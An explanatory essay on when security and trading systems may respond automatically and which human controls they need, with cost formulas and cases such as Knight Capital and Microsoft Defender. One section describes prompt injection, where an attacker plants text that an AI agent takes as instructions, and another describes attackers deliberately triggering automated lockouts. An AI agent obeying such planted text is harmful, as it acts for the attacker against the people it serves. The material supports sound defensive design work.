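# Automated responses to uncertain events and the human controls they need

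## Automated responses and uncertain processes

An automated responder is a system that detects an event, chooses a response and carries it out without waiting for a person. Examples include a program that freezes a bank card after an odd purchase and a car that brakes for an obstacle. Companies also use automated responders to defend computer networks, where an intruder can do a lot of damage before anyone reads the alert.

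Suppose an employee's account logs in at three in the morning from a country where the company has no staff, and starts copying customer records. Security software compares logs (the records that computers keep of logins, file transfers and commands) with a baseline of normal activity, and raises an alert because the login falls far outside that baseline. A second program matches the alert to a playbook, a list of actions that the security team wrote beforehand for this kind of event, then cancels the account's credentials and cuts the laptop off from the network. *Implementing SIEM and SOAR platforms* (2025), official guidance from Australia's cyber security agency, the Australian Signals Directorate, describes this arrangement. The software that detects the event is called SIEM (security information and event management), and the software that responds is called SOAR (security orchestration,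 automation and response).

The response ended the theft within seconds if a thief was using the account, but it locked out the sales director if the activity came from a business trip. The Directorate warns that a poorly configured platform may classify regular behaviour as an incident, isolate it and disrupt the service that it should protect.

A playbook runs the same steps for the same alert until somebody edits it. An AI agent is a system built on a language model that plans and takes actions with software tools, or, in the AI company Anthropic's definition, "models using tools in a loop". Faced with the same login, an agent might look up the director's travel bookings, check whether her phone is in the same city, and end one session while leaving the account open. Nobody wrote that sequence in advance, so a manager can't predict how an agent will handle the next incident by reading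 its steps beforehand, as she could with a playbook.

### Where the uncertainty comes from

A process is uncertain when the available data are not enough to determine what is happening or what an action will do. For example, a security team may know that a server is infected but not know which other services will stop when they unplug it.

The data are often incomplete. The Directorate gives the example of an organisation that collects logs from only ten of its twelve Active Directory servers, the machines that manage logins and permissions across a network. The detector has no record of what happens on the other two. Intruders create further gaps by altering or deleting logs to hide what they did. Collecting more logs can fill some of these gaps, but a detector that takes in too many tends to produce false alarms, and staff who face hundreds of them start to miss real events. According to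 the Directorate, security teams more often collect too much than too little.

Better data would not help where designers misjudged the conditions in which a system would be used. Hollnagel and Dekker (2024), in *The ironies of 'human factors'*, describe this as a gap between work as people imagine it and work as people do it, and they think no design can close it. One of their cases comes from a 1996 study of anaesthetic teams who received a new system for monitoring patients on heart-lung bypass. The default display did not let them follow rapid changes in blood pressure, so before each operation the technicians plugged in the cables, labelled the channels, zeroed the sensors and rearranged the screen. The teams came to call the result the "normal" screen. In the other case, Boeing added software to the 737 MAX that could push the aircraft's nose down, pilots did not know that it existed,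 and two aircraft crashed. Hollnagel and Dekker conclude that most systems work because people improvise around the designers' mistakes. The paper is theoretical, and although its examples are well chosen, it does not count how often improvisation rescues a system or how often it wrecks one.

Unlike a failing pump, an opponent such as a burglar can study the alarm system and adapt to it. Many network intruders now avoid malicious software entirely and use the administration tools already on the victim's machines, so their activity resembles a technician's normal work. An opponent can also trigger the response deliberately. If five wrong passwords lock an account, anyone who learns this can lock out any user.

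AI agents give the opponent another way to attack. An agent has to read web pages, documents and messages to be useful, and an attacker can plant text in them that the model treats as instructions. The programmer Simon Willison named this technique "prompt injection" in 2022. Raghavan and Schneier (2025), in *Agentic AI's OODA Loop Problem*, point out that the attacker then supplies the observations on which the agent acts. An agent can interpret its inputs accurately and still do what the attacker wants.

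### Schneier's argument for orchestration

In early 2017, the security technologist Bruce Schneier found many companies at the RSA Conference, a large security trade show, selling products that would replace human incident responders with computers. He responded that March in *Security Orchestration for an Uncertain World* (2017).

Schneier starts from the premise that people can automate only what they are certain about, and that responding to an intrusion is full of uncertainty. Vendors proposed collecting more data until the uncertainty went away. Schneier thought the US military had already tried that. In the 1990s, its planners expected satellites, drones and battlefield sensors to provide near-perfect information, which would let technology replace many soldiers. The wars in Afghanistan and Iraq showed how many gaps remained. Schneier wrote that data are not information, and information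 is not understanding. For example, a log can show that an account copied ten thousand files without showing why.

Schneier also drew on a lecture by the US general H. R. McMaster about how feeling certain changes an organisation. Commanders who believe they know what is going on focus on planning, synchronise everyone to the plan and run things from the centre, while those who recognise their uncertainty give the people nearest the event the authority to act on what they find. Schneier saw security teams drifting towards centralised planning and control even though they were uncertain about what was going on.

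Schneier wrote that automation is "fixed", while an incident changes by the minute and the attacker changes tactics in reply. He described the responders' work as an OODA loop (observe, orient, decide, act, then start again), a scheme that the US Air Force colonel John Boyd devised for fighter pilots. A response system therefore needs human controls, and it needs to be able to change during the incident. Schneier called for orchestration, in which people direct the response and computers carry out the parts that people already understand. Without that, he warned, "you're blindly trusting the machine", and automating an uncertain process can be dangerous.

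Schneier never says exactly what counts as a human control. A useful, broad definition is any means by which a person can approve, stop, reverse, override or change an automated response. Overriding here means giving a command that takes precedence over what the system would otherwise do.

The essay also lists areas where automation already worked: antivirus software, firewalls, patch management (the routine installation of software fixes) and authentication systems, which check passwords and other proofs of identity. Schneier concedes that none of these is perfect, but says they are almost always right and that engineers have built other systems to handle their errors. He understates the importance of this concession, because these systems act without certainty. Antivirus software can block a file without proof that it is malicious, and a login page can reject an employee who mistypes a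 password. These systems are tolerable because their errors are rare and people can easily repair them, for instance by resetting a password. Many more automated responses could meet that standard than could meet a standard of certainty.

Schneier's premise about rigidity fit the playbooks of 2017 but fits AI agents less well, because an agent can change its plan halfway through an incident. Security vendors already sell agents that take the first response actions, so the case for human direction now has to rest on whether the agent understands the incident. Schneier forecast that computers would eventually replace people at real-time incident response, and guessed that they would do so by learning to operate under uncertainty rather than by collecting enough data to remove it. In 2017 he called that science fiction that might come true in his readers' children's lifetimes. In February 2026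 he told a Google Cloud podcast that defenders would eventually match attackers who already work at computer speed, and that he expected "equally automated defense and patching", though he had not yet seen good defensive AI tools. Seth Rosenblatt's *How AI can boost defenders* (2026) gives the edited transcript.

Schneier had a commercial interest in the answer. He was chief technology officer of Resilient Systems, which sold a platform for human incident response teams. IBM bought the company in 2016, and he stayed until June 2019, according to his blog posts tagged "Resilient Systems". The essay mentions the product by name, and IBM later reprinted the whole text in a sales brief, IBM Resilient's *Orchestrated Response*. The brief recommends automating chores such as opening support tickets and looking up known threats, while people keep the decisions. Schneier's commercial interest doesn't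 make him wrong, and the vendors promising full automation also had something to sell. But the essay is an experienced practitioner's argument by analogy, and it doesn't compare incidents that people directed with incidents that machines handled alone.

### The work that automation leaves behind

Schneier's remedy works only if people are good at directing the machines, and an older paper, *Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983), gives reason to doubt that they will be. Lisanne Bainbridge, a psychologist at University College London, wrote about chemical plants and other process industries, with some examples from aircraft cockpits. She observed that designers who regard the human operator as unreliable automate every task they can and leave the operator with the tasks they could not work out how to automate. Those tasks are the hard ones, and they may have little in common with one another.

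Operators stop practising manual control when a controller does it for them. Bainbridge cites studies in which experienced operators moved a process to a new setting smoothly with very few adjustments, while beginners overshot and sent it swinging around the target. This skill fades without use, so an expert who has spent years watching an automatic controller may take over and control the process no better than a beginner. By then something has usually gone wrong, and the situation calls for more skill than normal.

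Knowledge fades as well, and a person who steps in suddenly does not know the recent history of the process. Bainbridge noted that manual operators sometimes came into the control room a quarter or half an hour before their shift to get a feel for what the plant was doing. An operator responding to an alarm has no time to do this. A security analyst's knowledge would also fade if she used to deal with fifty stolen accounts a week and now saw only the two that the software could not classify. She would no longer see the forty-eight easy cases that taught her what a normal one looks like.

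Bainbridge concluded that the most successful automatic systems, which rarely need a person, may need the greatest investment in training. She also knew of one plant where managers had to be present on the night shift because the operators otherwise switched the process to manual.

Her paper is short and rests on other people's studies, several of them small and some only loosely comparable with network defence. However, in *The ironies of automation still going strong at 30*, Baxter, Rooksby and colleagues (2012) reviewed published cases and found that the ironies she described had persisted as technology became faster and more reliable, and that new ones had appeared in cloud computing. They could not tell from these cases how widespread the problems were.

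### Approving an action and watching for mistakes

"Keeping a human in the loop" can mean two different jobs. The person may have to approve each action before the system takes it, or may monitor the system as it acts by itself and intervene if something looks wrong. Engineers often call the second job being "on the loop". With the three o'clock login, an approver decides whether the system should lock the account, while a monitor sees that the system has already locked it and can unlock it.

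Approval and monitoring lead to different outcomes when the person does nothing. If the approver is asleep, the account stays open and the thief keeps copying, whereas if the monitor is asleep, every lock goes through, including the mistaken ones. Customers therefore learn very little from a company's claim of human oversight unless the company says which kind it means and for which actions. It may well use both, with approval for shutting down a server and monitoring for locking an account.

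Approval delays every action, including harmless ones. It also depends on the approver actually judging each request, and people show automation bias, a tendency to accept automated output and discount evidence against it. Computer advice can also add work. Bainbridge mentions a study in which operators performed worse overall with a computer's help, because they still made the decisions themselves and then had to check the computer as well.

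People are bad at sustained monitoring. Citing laboratory studies going back to 1950, Bainbridge wrote that even a highly motivated person cannot maintain effective visual attention for more than about half an hour when very little happens. Alarms can help, but somebody has to notice when the alarm fails. She also raised a deeper problem: when a computer takes in more variables than a person can and decides faster, the person monitoring it cannot check its decisions in real time and can only judge whether they seem acceptable overall. Bainbridge accepted that engineers might have to slow the computer down and make it decide by methods a person can follow, even where this made the system less efficient.

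### The case for acting without people

The best argument against waiting for a person also comes from Bainbridge. She thought operators could shut a process down by hand if they had several minutes to work out what was happening. But some failures, such as some in a pressurised water nuclear reactor, run their course in a few seconds without warning. For these, she held that a reliable automatic response is necessary "whatever the investment needed". If engineers cannot provide one and the consequences of failure are unacceptable, they should not build the plant.

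Many security specialists now place network attacks in that class. Schneier's *Cybersecurity and the Gap Between Skill and Ability* (2026) describes AI models that can break into networks, steal data and deploy ransomware with little detailed direction. It quotes advice from the intelligence alliance of the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand that defenders should use AI to "respond faster to incidents". *AI Can Help Defend Against Cyberattacks* (2026), a commentary in *The Wall Street Journal*, discusses an espionage campaign in which AI carried out much of the attack autonomously. Anthropic used AI to detect and stop the campaign, but the attackers had been faster, and the commentary calls for defensive agents that can "react faster than any human".

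Companies have held back from automating security responses because staff fear being blamed for mistakes. Paul Nguyen, who runs the identity security firm Permiso, told the trade magazine CRN in *Automating More Security Decisions Key To Keeping Up With AI Attacks* that if "you take down the CEO's email, you're worried about getting fired". Nguyen too sells security products, but his remark reflects a real bias in how organisations weigh harm. Everybody notices a wrong lockout the same morning and somebody gets the blame, while it is much harder to blame anyone for damage that a quicker response would have prevented.

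People also make mistakes. Paul Fitts, a founder of human factors engineering, wrote in 1951 of "the relative fallibility of a man to a machine". Hollnagel and Dekker quote him in order to disagree, but Bainbridge argued that computers are better at decisions that designers can specify completely, because they make them more quickly and use more factors and more exact criteria. She also found that people can be impressive problem solvers when they have time, but do worse under time pressure. A tired analyst who has ninety seconds to approve a shutdown is working in conditions that suit people poorly.

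Raghavan and Schneier argue that speed can itself be a weakness, because faster decisions leave less time for verification: "Millisecond decisions result in millisecond compromises." An attacker who controls what the defending agent sees would benefit if the agent reacted instantly.

Both sides of the debate over automated responses agree that a system can reject a wrong password without consulting an analyst. They disagree about cases such as a night-time alert that ransomware is spreading through a hospital's network. If the system waits ten minutes for a person to respond, the malware may encrypt the patient records. But if it cuts the network immediately and the alarm is false, the doctors on duty needlessly lose access to those records.

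## Deciding which responses can run without a person

A security team can usually decide before an incident which responses can run without a person. The decision depends on how likely the alert is to be right, how much harm a wrong action would do, how much harm waiting for a person would do, and whether the action can be undone. The team should decide for each action rather than each alert, because the same alert can be reliable enough to justify locking a laptop but far from reliable enough to justify shutting down a server.

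### How often an alert is right

Suppose a company has 100,000 login sessions a day, 10 of which are attacks. Its detector catches 99% of the attacks and raises a false alarm on 0.1% of the ordinary sessions. On average, it produces 9.9 correct alerts a day (99% of 10) and about 100 false ones (0.1% of 99,990). Only about 9% of its alerts are right, although most people would guess that almost all of them are.

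The general formula, which follows from Bayes' theorem, is

p = br / (br + (1 − b)f)

where p is the probability that an alert is right, b is the share of sessions that are attacks (the base rate), r is the share of attacks that the detector catches, and f is the false alarm rate.

People who judge the detector by r and f alone, and ignore b, commit the base-rate fallacy. *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (Axelsson, 2000) uses the example of a small site with a million log records and two intrusions a day, each leaving traces in ten records. Even if the detector missed nothing, it would need a false alarm rate of 1 in 100,000 for two-thirds of its alarms to be genuine. At 1 in 1,000, about 2% would be genuine. If the detector caught only 70% of intrusions but kept the 1 in 100,000 rate, 58% of its alarms would still be genuine, so a team that wants trustworthy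 alerts gains far more by cutting false alarms than by catching more attacks.

Axelsson assumed his numbers, but the figures working teams report are not much better. In *Can Risk-Based Alerting Mitigate Cybersecurity Alert Fatigue?*, Uetz, Bönninghausen and colleagues (2026) quote one team whose share of genuine alerts rose from 7.07% to 33% after it changed how it combined alerts, and another whose share of false alerts fell from 78% to 48%. The paper calls this evidence anecdotal.

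Both teams had adopted risk-based alerting, which groups the alerts about one user or machine and triggers a review only when together they look suspicious. Uetz and colleagues tested the idea on eight sets of alerts from five environments, four of them test networks. They scored each alert by its severity, its rarity, whether it recurred on a regular schedule, and the number and variety of other alerts around it. On average, a real alert outranked a false one about 92% of the time, compared with 72% when they ranked alerts by severity alone.

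Combining signals has the same effect in the example. Suppose the company adds a second detector that fires on half of the real attacks and 1% of the false alarms. On a typical day, about five real attacks and one false alarm would trip both detectors, so p is about 83% for those alerts. For alerts that trip only the original detector, p drops to about 5%.

Analysts can use a good ranking of alerts to decide where to start, but an automatic response requires the probability that an alert is an attack. A detector's confidence score of 0.9 means a 90% probability only if the detector is calibrated, meaning that about 90% of past alerts with that score were attacks. The survey *AI-Driven Security Alert Screening and Alert Fatigue Mitigation in Security Operations Centers* (2026) describes a proposal to give analysts calibrated scores, together with thresholds that reflect how harmful each kind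 of error is.

### Acting, asking or leaving alone

At 9%, neither simple policy looks attractive. *Intrusion-Detection Policies for IT Security Breaches* points out that acting on every signal is expensive because most are false, while ignoring the signals makes the detector useless. Asking a person is a third option, but it also takes time and money.

To compare the options, let D be the loss from acting against an ordinary session and L the loss from ignoring an attack. Let h be the loss from carrying out a review, and δ the extra loss an attack causes while it awaits review. All four are measured relative to the right response, so immediately locking out a real attacker and leaving an honest user alone both count as zero loss.

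If the system acts, it is wrong with probability 1 − p, so the expected cost is (1 − p)D. If it leaves the session alone, the expected cost is pL. If it asks a person, the company pays h for every alert and loses another δ whenever the attack is real, for an expected cost of h + pδ. The team should choose the option with the lowest expected cost. Asking costs more in practice than this formula gives, because it assumes the reviewer is always right and real reviewers make mistakes.

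Suppose that L is $20,000, h is $100 and δ is $5,000. A wrongly locked laptop costs $200 in lost work and help-desk time, while wrongly cutting off a critical server costs $50,000. With p at 9%, the expected costs per alert are:

| Choice | Laptop (D = $200) | Critical server (D = $50,000) |
|---|---|---|
| Act automatically | $182 | $45,500 |
| Leave alone | $1,800 | $1,800 |
| Ask a person | $550 | $550 |

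The system should lock the laptop automatically and refer the decision about the server to a person. About ten of every eleven locked laptops will belong to honest employees. Automatic locking is still worthwhile, although it falls far short of Schneier's standard of certainty.

Rearranging the formulas shows that acting is better than asking when p is above (D − h)/(D + δ), which is 1.9% for the laptop and 91% for the server. Asking is better than leaving the machine alone when p is above h/(L − δ), which is 0.67% for both machines.

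The threshold between acting and asking does not depend on L, the cost of a full breach. A team that has already ruled out ignoring the alert therefore doesn't need to estimate L, which nobody can do well. It needs only δ, the cost of the delay, and a rough figure will often do. Locking the laptop remains the best choice as long as δ is more than about $900, so the estimate of $5,000 could be five times too high without changing the decision.

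For the server, acting automatically is cheaper than asking only if δ exceeds about $500,000. Ransomware encrypting patient records could plausibly do that much damage in ten minutes, but cutting off a hospital's network by mistake could also cost far more than $50,000. Few hospitals would want to put a price on harm to patients, but they can still use the ratio of false alarms to real attacks. At p = 9% that ratio is ten to one, so, ignoring the small cost of the review, the hospital should cut off the network automatically only if it would accept ten needless disconnections to avoid one delayed response.

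### What undo is worth

D depends on how easily the action can be reversed. Suppose a locked laptop costs the company $50 an hour and the help desk takes four hours to restore it, which gives the $200. If the system erased the laptop instead, a mistake might destroy $5,000 worth of work. The expected cost of acting would then be $4,550, against $550 for asking a person. The same alert therefore justifies an automatic lock, but a person should approve the erasure unless p is above 49%.

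Being able to undo an action helps much less when nobody is available to undo it. If the system wrongly locks the laptop at nine on Friday evening and the help desk opens at nine on Monday, the lock lasts 60 hours and costs $3,000, assuming the employee needed the laptop all weekend. The lock is then too expensive to automate, at least if an analyst is on call to review the alert. Teams should measure how long it takes to reverse an action at a bad time, and include any losses that reversing it doesn't recover, such as a sale the director lost while she was locked out.

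A team can sort a whole set of playbooks in this way:

1. List each action separately for each kind of machine or account. "Respond to a suspicious login" is too broad to price.
2. Estimate p from past alerts of the same kind that people investigated. A vendor's detection rate does not give p.
3. Estimate D by reversing the action in a drill, outside office hours, and timing it.
4. Measure how long reviewers take to answer, including the nights when they don't, and estimate what an attacker could do in that time.
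5. Calculate the three costs with both optimistic and pessimistic estimates. Automate the action if it is cheapest in both cases.
6. If the answer changes with the estimates, look for a smaller action that is easier to undo, such as ending one session instead of disabling the account.

### How a sound decision expires

Now suppose a software update changes how ordinary logins look to the detector, and the false alarm rate rises from 0.1% to 1%. The detector still catches 9.9 attacks a day, but it also raises about 1,000 false alarms, so p falls to about 1%. Locking a laptop now has an expected cost of $198, against $196 for leaving it alone and $149 for asking a person. The automatic lock has gone from the cheapest choice to the most expensive, even though the company hasn't changed its playbook. The daily cost of wrong locks rises from about $20,000 to $200,000.

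Asking a person has the lowest calculated cost, but it would require about 1,010 reviews a day. If the backlog raises the cost of a review above $147, even ignoring the alerts becomes cheaper than asking. The team then has to repair the detector, because none of the three choices is good.

The decision to automate a response can also become outdated without any fault in the software. If attacks fell from ten a day to two and the detector stayed the same, p would drop to about 1.9%, which is at the threshold for locking laptops automatically.

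Microsoft customers had a sudden rise in false alarms in April 2025. Microsoft had found that it was logging some users' refresh tokens, the credentials that keep a person signed in. It cancelled the tokens as a precaution, which accidentally generated alerts that the users' credentials might have leaked. In Office 365 IT Pros' *An Account Blocked by MACE Credential Revocation* (2025), an administrator describes waking on a Saturday to a blocked account. The audit log showed that Microsoft had added an unfamiliar component to the organisation's system at 05:00, and that it had acted on the account a minute later. Microsoft's service health page showed no problem. The administrator suspected a false alarm but reset the password anyway, which unblocked the account. TechRadar's *A Microsoft Entra security update is locking users out of their accounts* reported mass lockouts at various organisations.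 The self-service password reset kept D low for anyone who could use it.

Cloudflare (2025), which filters traffic for many websites, reported that a change to database permissions on 18 November 2025 corrupted a file used by its bot detector. On its older servers, every request then received a bot score of zero, so customers whose rules blocked bots would have turned away many real visitors. A score that is the same for every request carries no information, so p falls all the way to the base rate. A similar problem occurred on a smaller scale two weeks later. IsDown's *Outage in Cloudflare* (2025) reproduces a notice that an incorrect bot score of 1 might be increasing blocked traffic.

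The number of alerts per day is the easiest warning sign to monitor, because nobody has to investigate the alerts to count them. In the example, it jumps from 110 to about 1,010. With ten attacks a day, automatic locking stops being worthwhile at about 515 alerts, so the team can note that threshold in the playbook. But a wave of real attacks would also raise the count, and would make automatic locking more valuable.

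To tell the two apart, somebody has to investigate a sample of the alerts. Teams easily lose this information when they automate, because analysts no longer look at the cases the system handles. A random sample of 100 alerts would contain about nine real attacks if p were still 9% and about one if p had fallen to 1%. Only about one sample in 200 would contain two or fewer attacks if p were still 9%. At $100 a review, the sample costs $10,000, which is small compared with an extra $180,000 a day in wrong locks.

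Requests to unlock accounts also help the team count mistaken locks, since they come mostly from honest employees, but the count will be too low wherever people can reset their own passwords. The team should also keep timing its reviews and reversals, because a slower help desk raises D and a slower reviewer raises δ even when the detector works perfectly.

### Systems that learn when to ask

In 1957, C. K. Chow studied character recognition systems that could reject a case, meaning decline to classify it. *Consistent Learning-to-Defer with Expert-Conditional Advice* (2026) credits his 1970 paper with the trade-off between errors and rejections. Under Chow's rule, a classifier should reject a case when the expected cost of its best guess exceeds a fixed cost of rejection. The three-way rule reduces to this if both kinds of error cost the same and waiting costs nothing. With D and L both at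 $20,000 and a review at $100, the system would ask a person whenever p was between 0.5% and 99.5%.

Chow's rule assigns a penalty to rejection but does not account for how well the person handles the rejected case. Learning-to-defer methods train a model to take this into account. *Learning to Defer under Expert Drift* (Mou, Wynn and Nalisnick, 2026) gives the standard rule, under which the system should hand over a case when the person's chance of being right is at least as high as the model's confidence in its best answer. *Density-Ratio Losses for Post-Hoc Learning to Defer* (2026) includes a proof that one kind of learned deferral rule is equivalent to Chow's.

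The standard rule would be dangerous in the login example because it treats a missed attack and a false alarm as equally bad. At p = 9%, the model would classify the session as ordinary and be right 91% of the time. If the reviewer were right only 88% of the time, the system would decide the case itself and leave the account open, at an expected cost of $1,800. A designer who uses learning to defer for automated responses has to include the cost of each kind of error in the rule.

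Mou and colleagues studied a different weakness of most such systems, which treat the person's accuracy as fixed. They cite a study of 197 radiologists reading mammograms, who correctly cleared 82.74% of healthy cases in the early morning but 71.70% in the late morning. Their system learns how a person's accuracy changes over a session and hands the person fewer cases when it drops. In an image-labelling task that followed the accuracy curves of three real annotators, this raised overall accuracy by 0.9 to 3.3 percentage points compared with a system that ignored time.

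The annotators in that test were simulated, although replaying the real people's answers gave similar gains. Mou and colleagues exaggerated the fatigue in a chest X-ray test to make the methods easier to tell apart, so the gain there probably overstates what a hospital would see. They also note that a system that rarely defers to a person cannot detect when that person has recovered. They suggest deferring occasionally to check, which is the same remedy as sampling the alerts that nobody reviews.

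### Confidence thresholds in practice

Microsoft publishes more detail than most vendors about when its software acts alone. Automatic attack disruption, a feature of Microsoft Defender, combines signals from laptops, email and user accounts, then disables accounts or cuts off devices that it links to an attack. Microsoft says it keeps the precision of the detectors for these actions, which is the same quantity as p, at 99% or higher, measured on real customer data. The company runs each new detector in an audit mode before release, then rolls it out gradually.

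At p = 99%, cutting off the critical server in the example would have an expected cost of $500, compared with $5,050 for asking a person and waiting. A detector this precise can act on expensive machines as well as cheap ones. But the 99% covers all customers and all kinds of incident, and the detector might be less precise on a company's unusual old database server. Precision also doesn't measure how many attacks the feature misses, and Microsoft's overview gives no figure for that.

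Microsoft also limits what the actions can do. According to its 2026 announcement, automatic device isolation applies only to workstations and ends after a set time, though staff can release a device earlier. For critical machines, Defender uses narrower blocking that is supposed to stop the attack from spreading while the machine keeps working. Staff can re-enable an account or release a device from the Action center page, according to Microsoft's *Details and results of an automatic attack disruption action*.

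The announcement describes an attack on the direct-selling company QNET, in which a user opened a malicious file and Defender isolated the laptop 128 seconds after the first alert. The system spent 102 of those seconds correlating the evidence and deciding, and 26 carrying out the decision. An analyst who had to read the alert and approve the isolation would probably have taken longer. This is a single success that the vendor chose to publish, so it is evidence of the feature's speed but not of how often it acts correctly.

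### Responses that an attacker sets off

Any figure for p is based on past events, but an attacker who knows how the response works can choose when to trigger it. In the simplest case, an account locks after five wrong passwords, so an attacker can lock out its user by entering five. If usernames follow a pattern such as first name and surname, a short program can lock out a company of 1,000 people with 5,000 guesses. Elastic's rule *Microsoft Entra ID Exccessive Account Lockouts Detected* detects such bursts. Elastic treats them as a likely sign of password guessing across many accounts and advises analysts to check whether the targets include administrators. Employees are locked out whether the attacker wanted their passwords or only wanted to stop them working.

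The $200 cost of a wrong lock also doesn't hold in a mass lockout. That figure is based on the help desk fixing the lock in four hours, but the help desk can't fix 1,000 accounts in that time, and some of its own staff may be locked out.

In *Autonomous Defense Induced Disruption*, Enriquez (2026) tested a more elaborate version against Microsoft's attack disruption. He built a small company network with 18 user accounts and imitated an intruder working by hand across several of them, according to CSO Online's *Microsoft previews automatic device isolation in Defender for Endpoint* (2026). When Defender reached its confidence threshold, it disabled all 18 accounts, including the local domain administrator's, which left the domain inaccessible.

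The detector was arguably right to flag Enriquez's activity, which was meant to look like an attack and did. An incident like this could count as a success in Microsoft's precision figure. The three-way rule fails here for a similar reason. It treats action against a real attack as harmless, but disabling every account is the wrong response to an intruder who controls a few. A team should therefore estimate the harm an action would do if the system took it against everyone at once, and check whether anyone could still reverse it.

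The test was one student's experiment on one small network, and it does not show how often real intruders try this. Microsoft declined to comment on the paper but told CSO Online that customers should keep attack disruption on, because even a few extra minutes can be very damaging in a complex attack. It also advised them to exclude particular users or devices where necessary. Johannes Ullrich, dean of research at the SANS Institute, which published the paper, said that attackers could use badly configured features of this kind to lock out administrators and delay the response.

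Enriquez had also seen a milder case in a real company in 2025. An employee typed a password into a phishing site, and within minutes Defender disabled the account and restricted logins on several devices. The analysts did not realise their own software was doing this, so they took the restrictions as a sign that an attacker was spreading through the network and called in the security leadership.

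Excluding the administrators' accounts would let the people who have to undo a mistake keep their access. But it would also make those accounts more attractive to an intruder, because Defender would not disable them automatically. Microsoft's *Exclude assets from automated responses in automatic attack disruption* advises against exclusions because they weaken protection against serious attacks. Excluding only one or two emergency accounts, with strong authentication and close monitoring, seems a better compromise than excluding the whole IT department.

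The settings also need careful reading. Defender has several "Semi" automation levels for groups of devices, including one that requires approval for all remediation actions. According to Microsoft's configuration guide, attack disruption can still act at the Semi level without manual approval, although an administrator who picked the all-approval option might reasonably expect to approve every containment. Microsoft's *Configure Defender for Identity automated response exclusions* notes that exclusions do not apply to responses triggered by custom detections, the rules that customers write themselves. A company could therefore exclude its emergency account from attack disruption and still lock it with one of its own rules.

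## Limiting the damage before anyone can react

An automated response can misfire even if a team has estimated every consequence correctly, because software has bugs and detectors drift. The damage then depends on how fast the system works and how long people take to stop it. An automatic limit is a fixed bound on a response's size, speed or scope that the system enforces without human intervention.

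### Rate of harm and time to stop

As a rough rule,

total harm = rate of harm × (time to notice + time to decide + time to stop)

Suppose a faulty playbook locks one laptop every two seconds, and each wrong lock costs $200, as in the earlier example. The company loses $6,000 a minute. If the analyst on duty takes ten minutes to notice, fifteen to work out what is happening and five to switch the playbook off, it will have locked 900 laptops and the company will have lost $180,000. If the analyst were twice as fast, the company would still lose $90,000. But if the playbook could lock only 20 laptops before someone had to renew its permission, it would stop after 40 seconds, and the company would lose $4,000.

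A team can find out whether it needs an automatic limit on damage by dividing the largest loss it would accept by the rate of harm, which gives the time it has to react. A company that is losing $100 a second and could bear a loss of $10,000 would have 100 seconds. Hardly anyone can read an alert, understand it and act on it that quickly at three in the morning, so the limit has to be automatic. The formula assumes a steady rate, so it overestimates the time available when harm compounds, for example when each server that fails pushes its work onto the others.

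### How Knight Capital lost $460 million

Knight Capital was a stockbroker that handled about a tenth of all trading in US-listed shares. On 1 August 2012, its software mistakenly bought and sold billions of dollars' worth of shares. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates US securities markets, investigated, and its *Order Instituting Administrative and Cease-and-Desist Proceedings* (2013) describes what went wrong.

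Knight's order router, SMARS, split each customer's order into smaller ones and sent them to exchanges. Knight stopped using one of the router's functions, Power Peg, in 2003 but left the code on its servers. A counter had added up the shares traded and stopped Power Peg when the customer's order was complete. In 2005 Knight moved that counter earlier in the software and didn't retest Power Peg. After the move, Power Peg would keep sending orders indefinitely if anything switched it on.

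In July 2012 Knight prepared for a new programme at the New York Stock Exchange for small investors' orders. Its code for the programme reused a flag, a yes-or-no marker on an order, that had formerly switched on Power Peg. Reusing the flag was safe only if Knight removed the Power Peg code from all eight of the router's servers. Starting on 27 July, technicians installed the new code on a few servers at a time, but one technician missed the eighth. Nobody checked the work, and Knight had no written procedure requiring a check.

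The first warnings came at about 8:01 a.m. on 1 August, when an internal system started sending a group of staff emails that mentioned the router and the error "Power Peg disabled". It sent 97 of them before the market opened at 9:30. Knight had not designed the emails as alerts, staff generally didn't review them, and nobody acted on them.

When the market opened, seven servers handled the new orders correctly. On the eighth, the flag switched on Power Peg, which kept sending orders to the exchanges regardless of how many shares Knight had already traded. Another part of Knight's software had recorded that the customers' orders were complete, but it didn't pass this to the router.

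Senior staff soon saw large positions building up in one account. The account mixed trades from several sources, including trades the software couldn't match to a customer's order, so they couldn't quickly tell where the new ones were coming from. Their monitoring screen showed the positions but not the limits, which they had to remember. It also gave no automatic alerts and lagged when trading was heavy.

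Knight had no written criteria for disconnecting a faulty system, so its technology team looked for the fault while the router kept trading. In one attempt to fix it, the team removed the new code from the seven servers where it worked. Incoming orders still carried the flag, which now activated Power Peg on those servers too. This spread the fault from one server to eight, although undoing the most recent change is usually a sensible first move.

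### What a working limit would have saved

In about 45 minutes, the router turned 212 customer orders into more than 4 million completed trades. Knight ended up owning about $3.5 billion of shares in 80 companies and had sold about $3.15 billion of shares it did not own in 74 others. It lost more than $460 million on these positions, an average of about $10 million for each minute the fault lasted. Other investors were also affected, as prices moved by more than 10% in 37 stocks while Knight accounted for more than half of the trading in them.

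The account where the trades accumulated had a $2 million limit, but Knight had not connected it to any system that could block orders. At the average pace of trading, the account would have reached the limit in about a second. Trading was probably slower at first, when only one server was faulty, but even at a tenth of the average pace it would have reached the limit in about eight seconds. Knight lost about 7% of the value of its positions, which would be $140,000 on a $2 million position.

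A hard stop at $2 million might sometimes have halted normal trading, since the account also collected other trades. But Knight could have set a much looser limit and still absorbed the loss. At the average pace, a $100 million limit would have tripped in about 41 seconds, with a loss of around $7 million.

Knight settled the case without admitting or denying the findings, so no court tested the SEC's account. The SEC also formed its view that a second technician could have prevented the failure in hindsight. The case for a connected limit is stronger, because the limit would have worked regardless of what caused the excess orders.

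### Kinds of automatic limit

Knight had controls against mistaken orders, but most of them acted before orders reached the router, where the fault was. Knight also capped how far an order's price could be from the market price, but the cap didn't apply to orders that arrived before the market opened, as all 212 did. A limit is most useful at the last point before an action takes effect, where it can catch errors from every earlier stage.

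The simplest limit compares output with input. If a customer asks for 500 shares, the router shouldn't buy 501. This check requires no estimate of normal activity, and at Knight it could have stopped each order almost as soon as the router exceeded the requested amount. A security team could compare the accounts a playbook disables with those named in the evidence. The check doesn't help when the input is wrong, because the output can still match it perfectly. In October 2011, after a weekend disaster drill, a Knight trading desk mistakenly kept using test data to quote prices on Monday morning, and the firm lost nearly $7.5 million.

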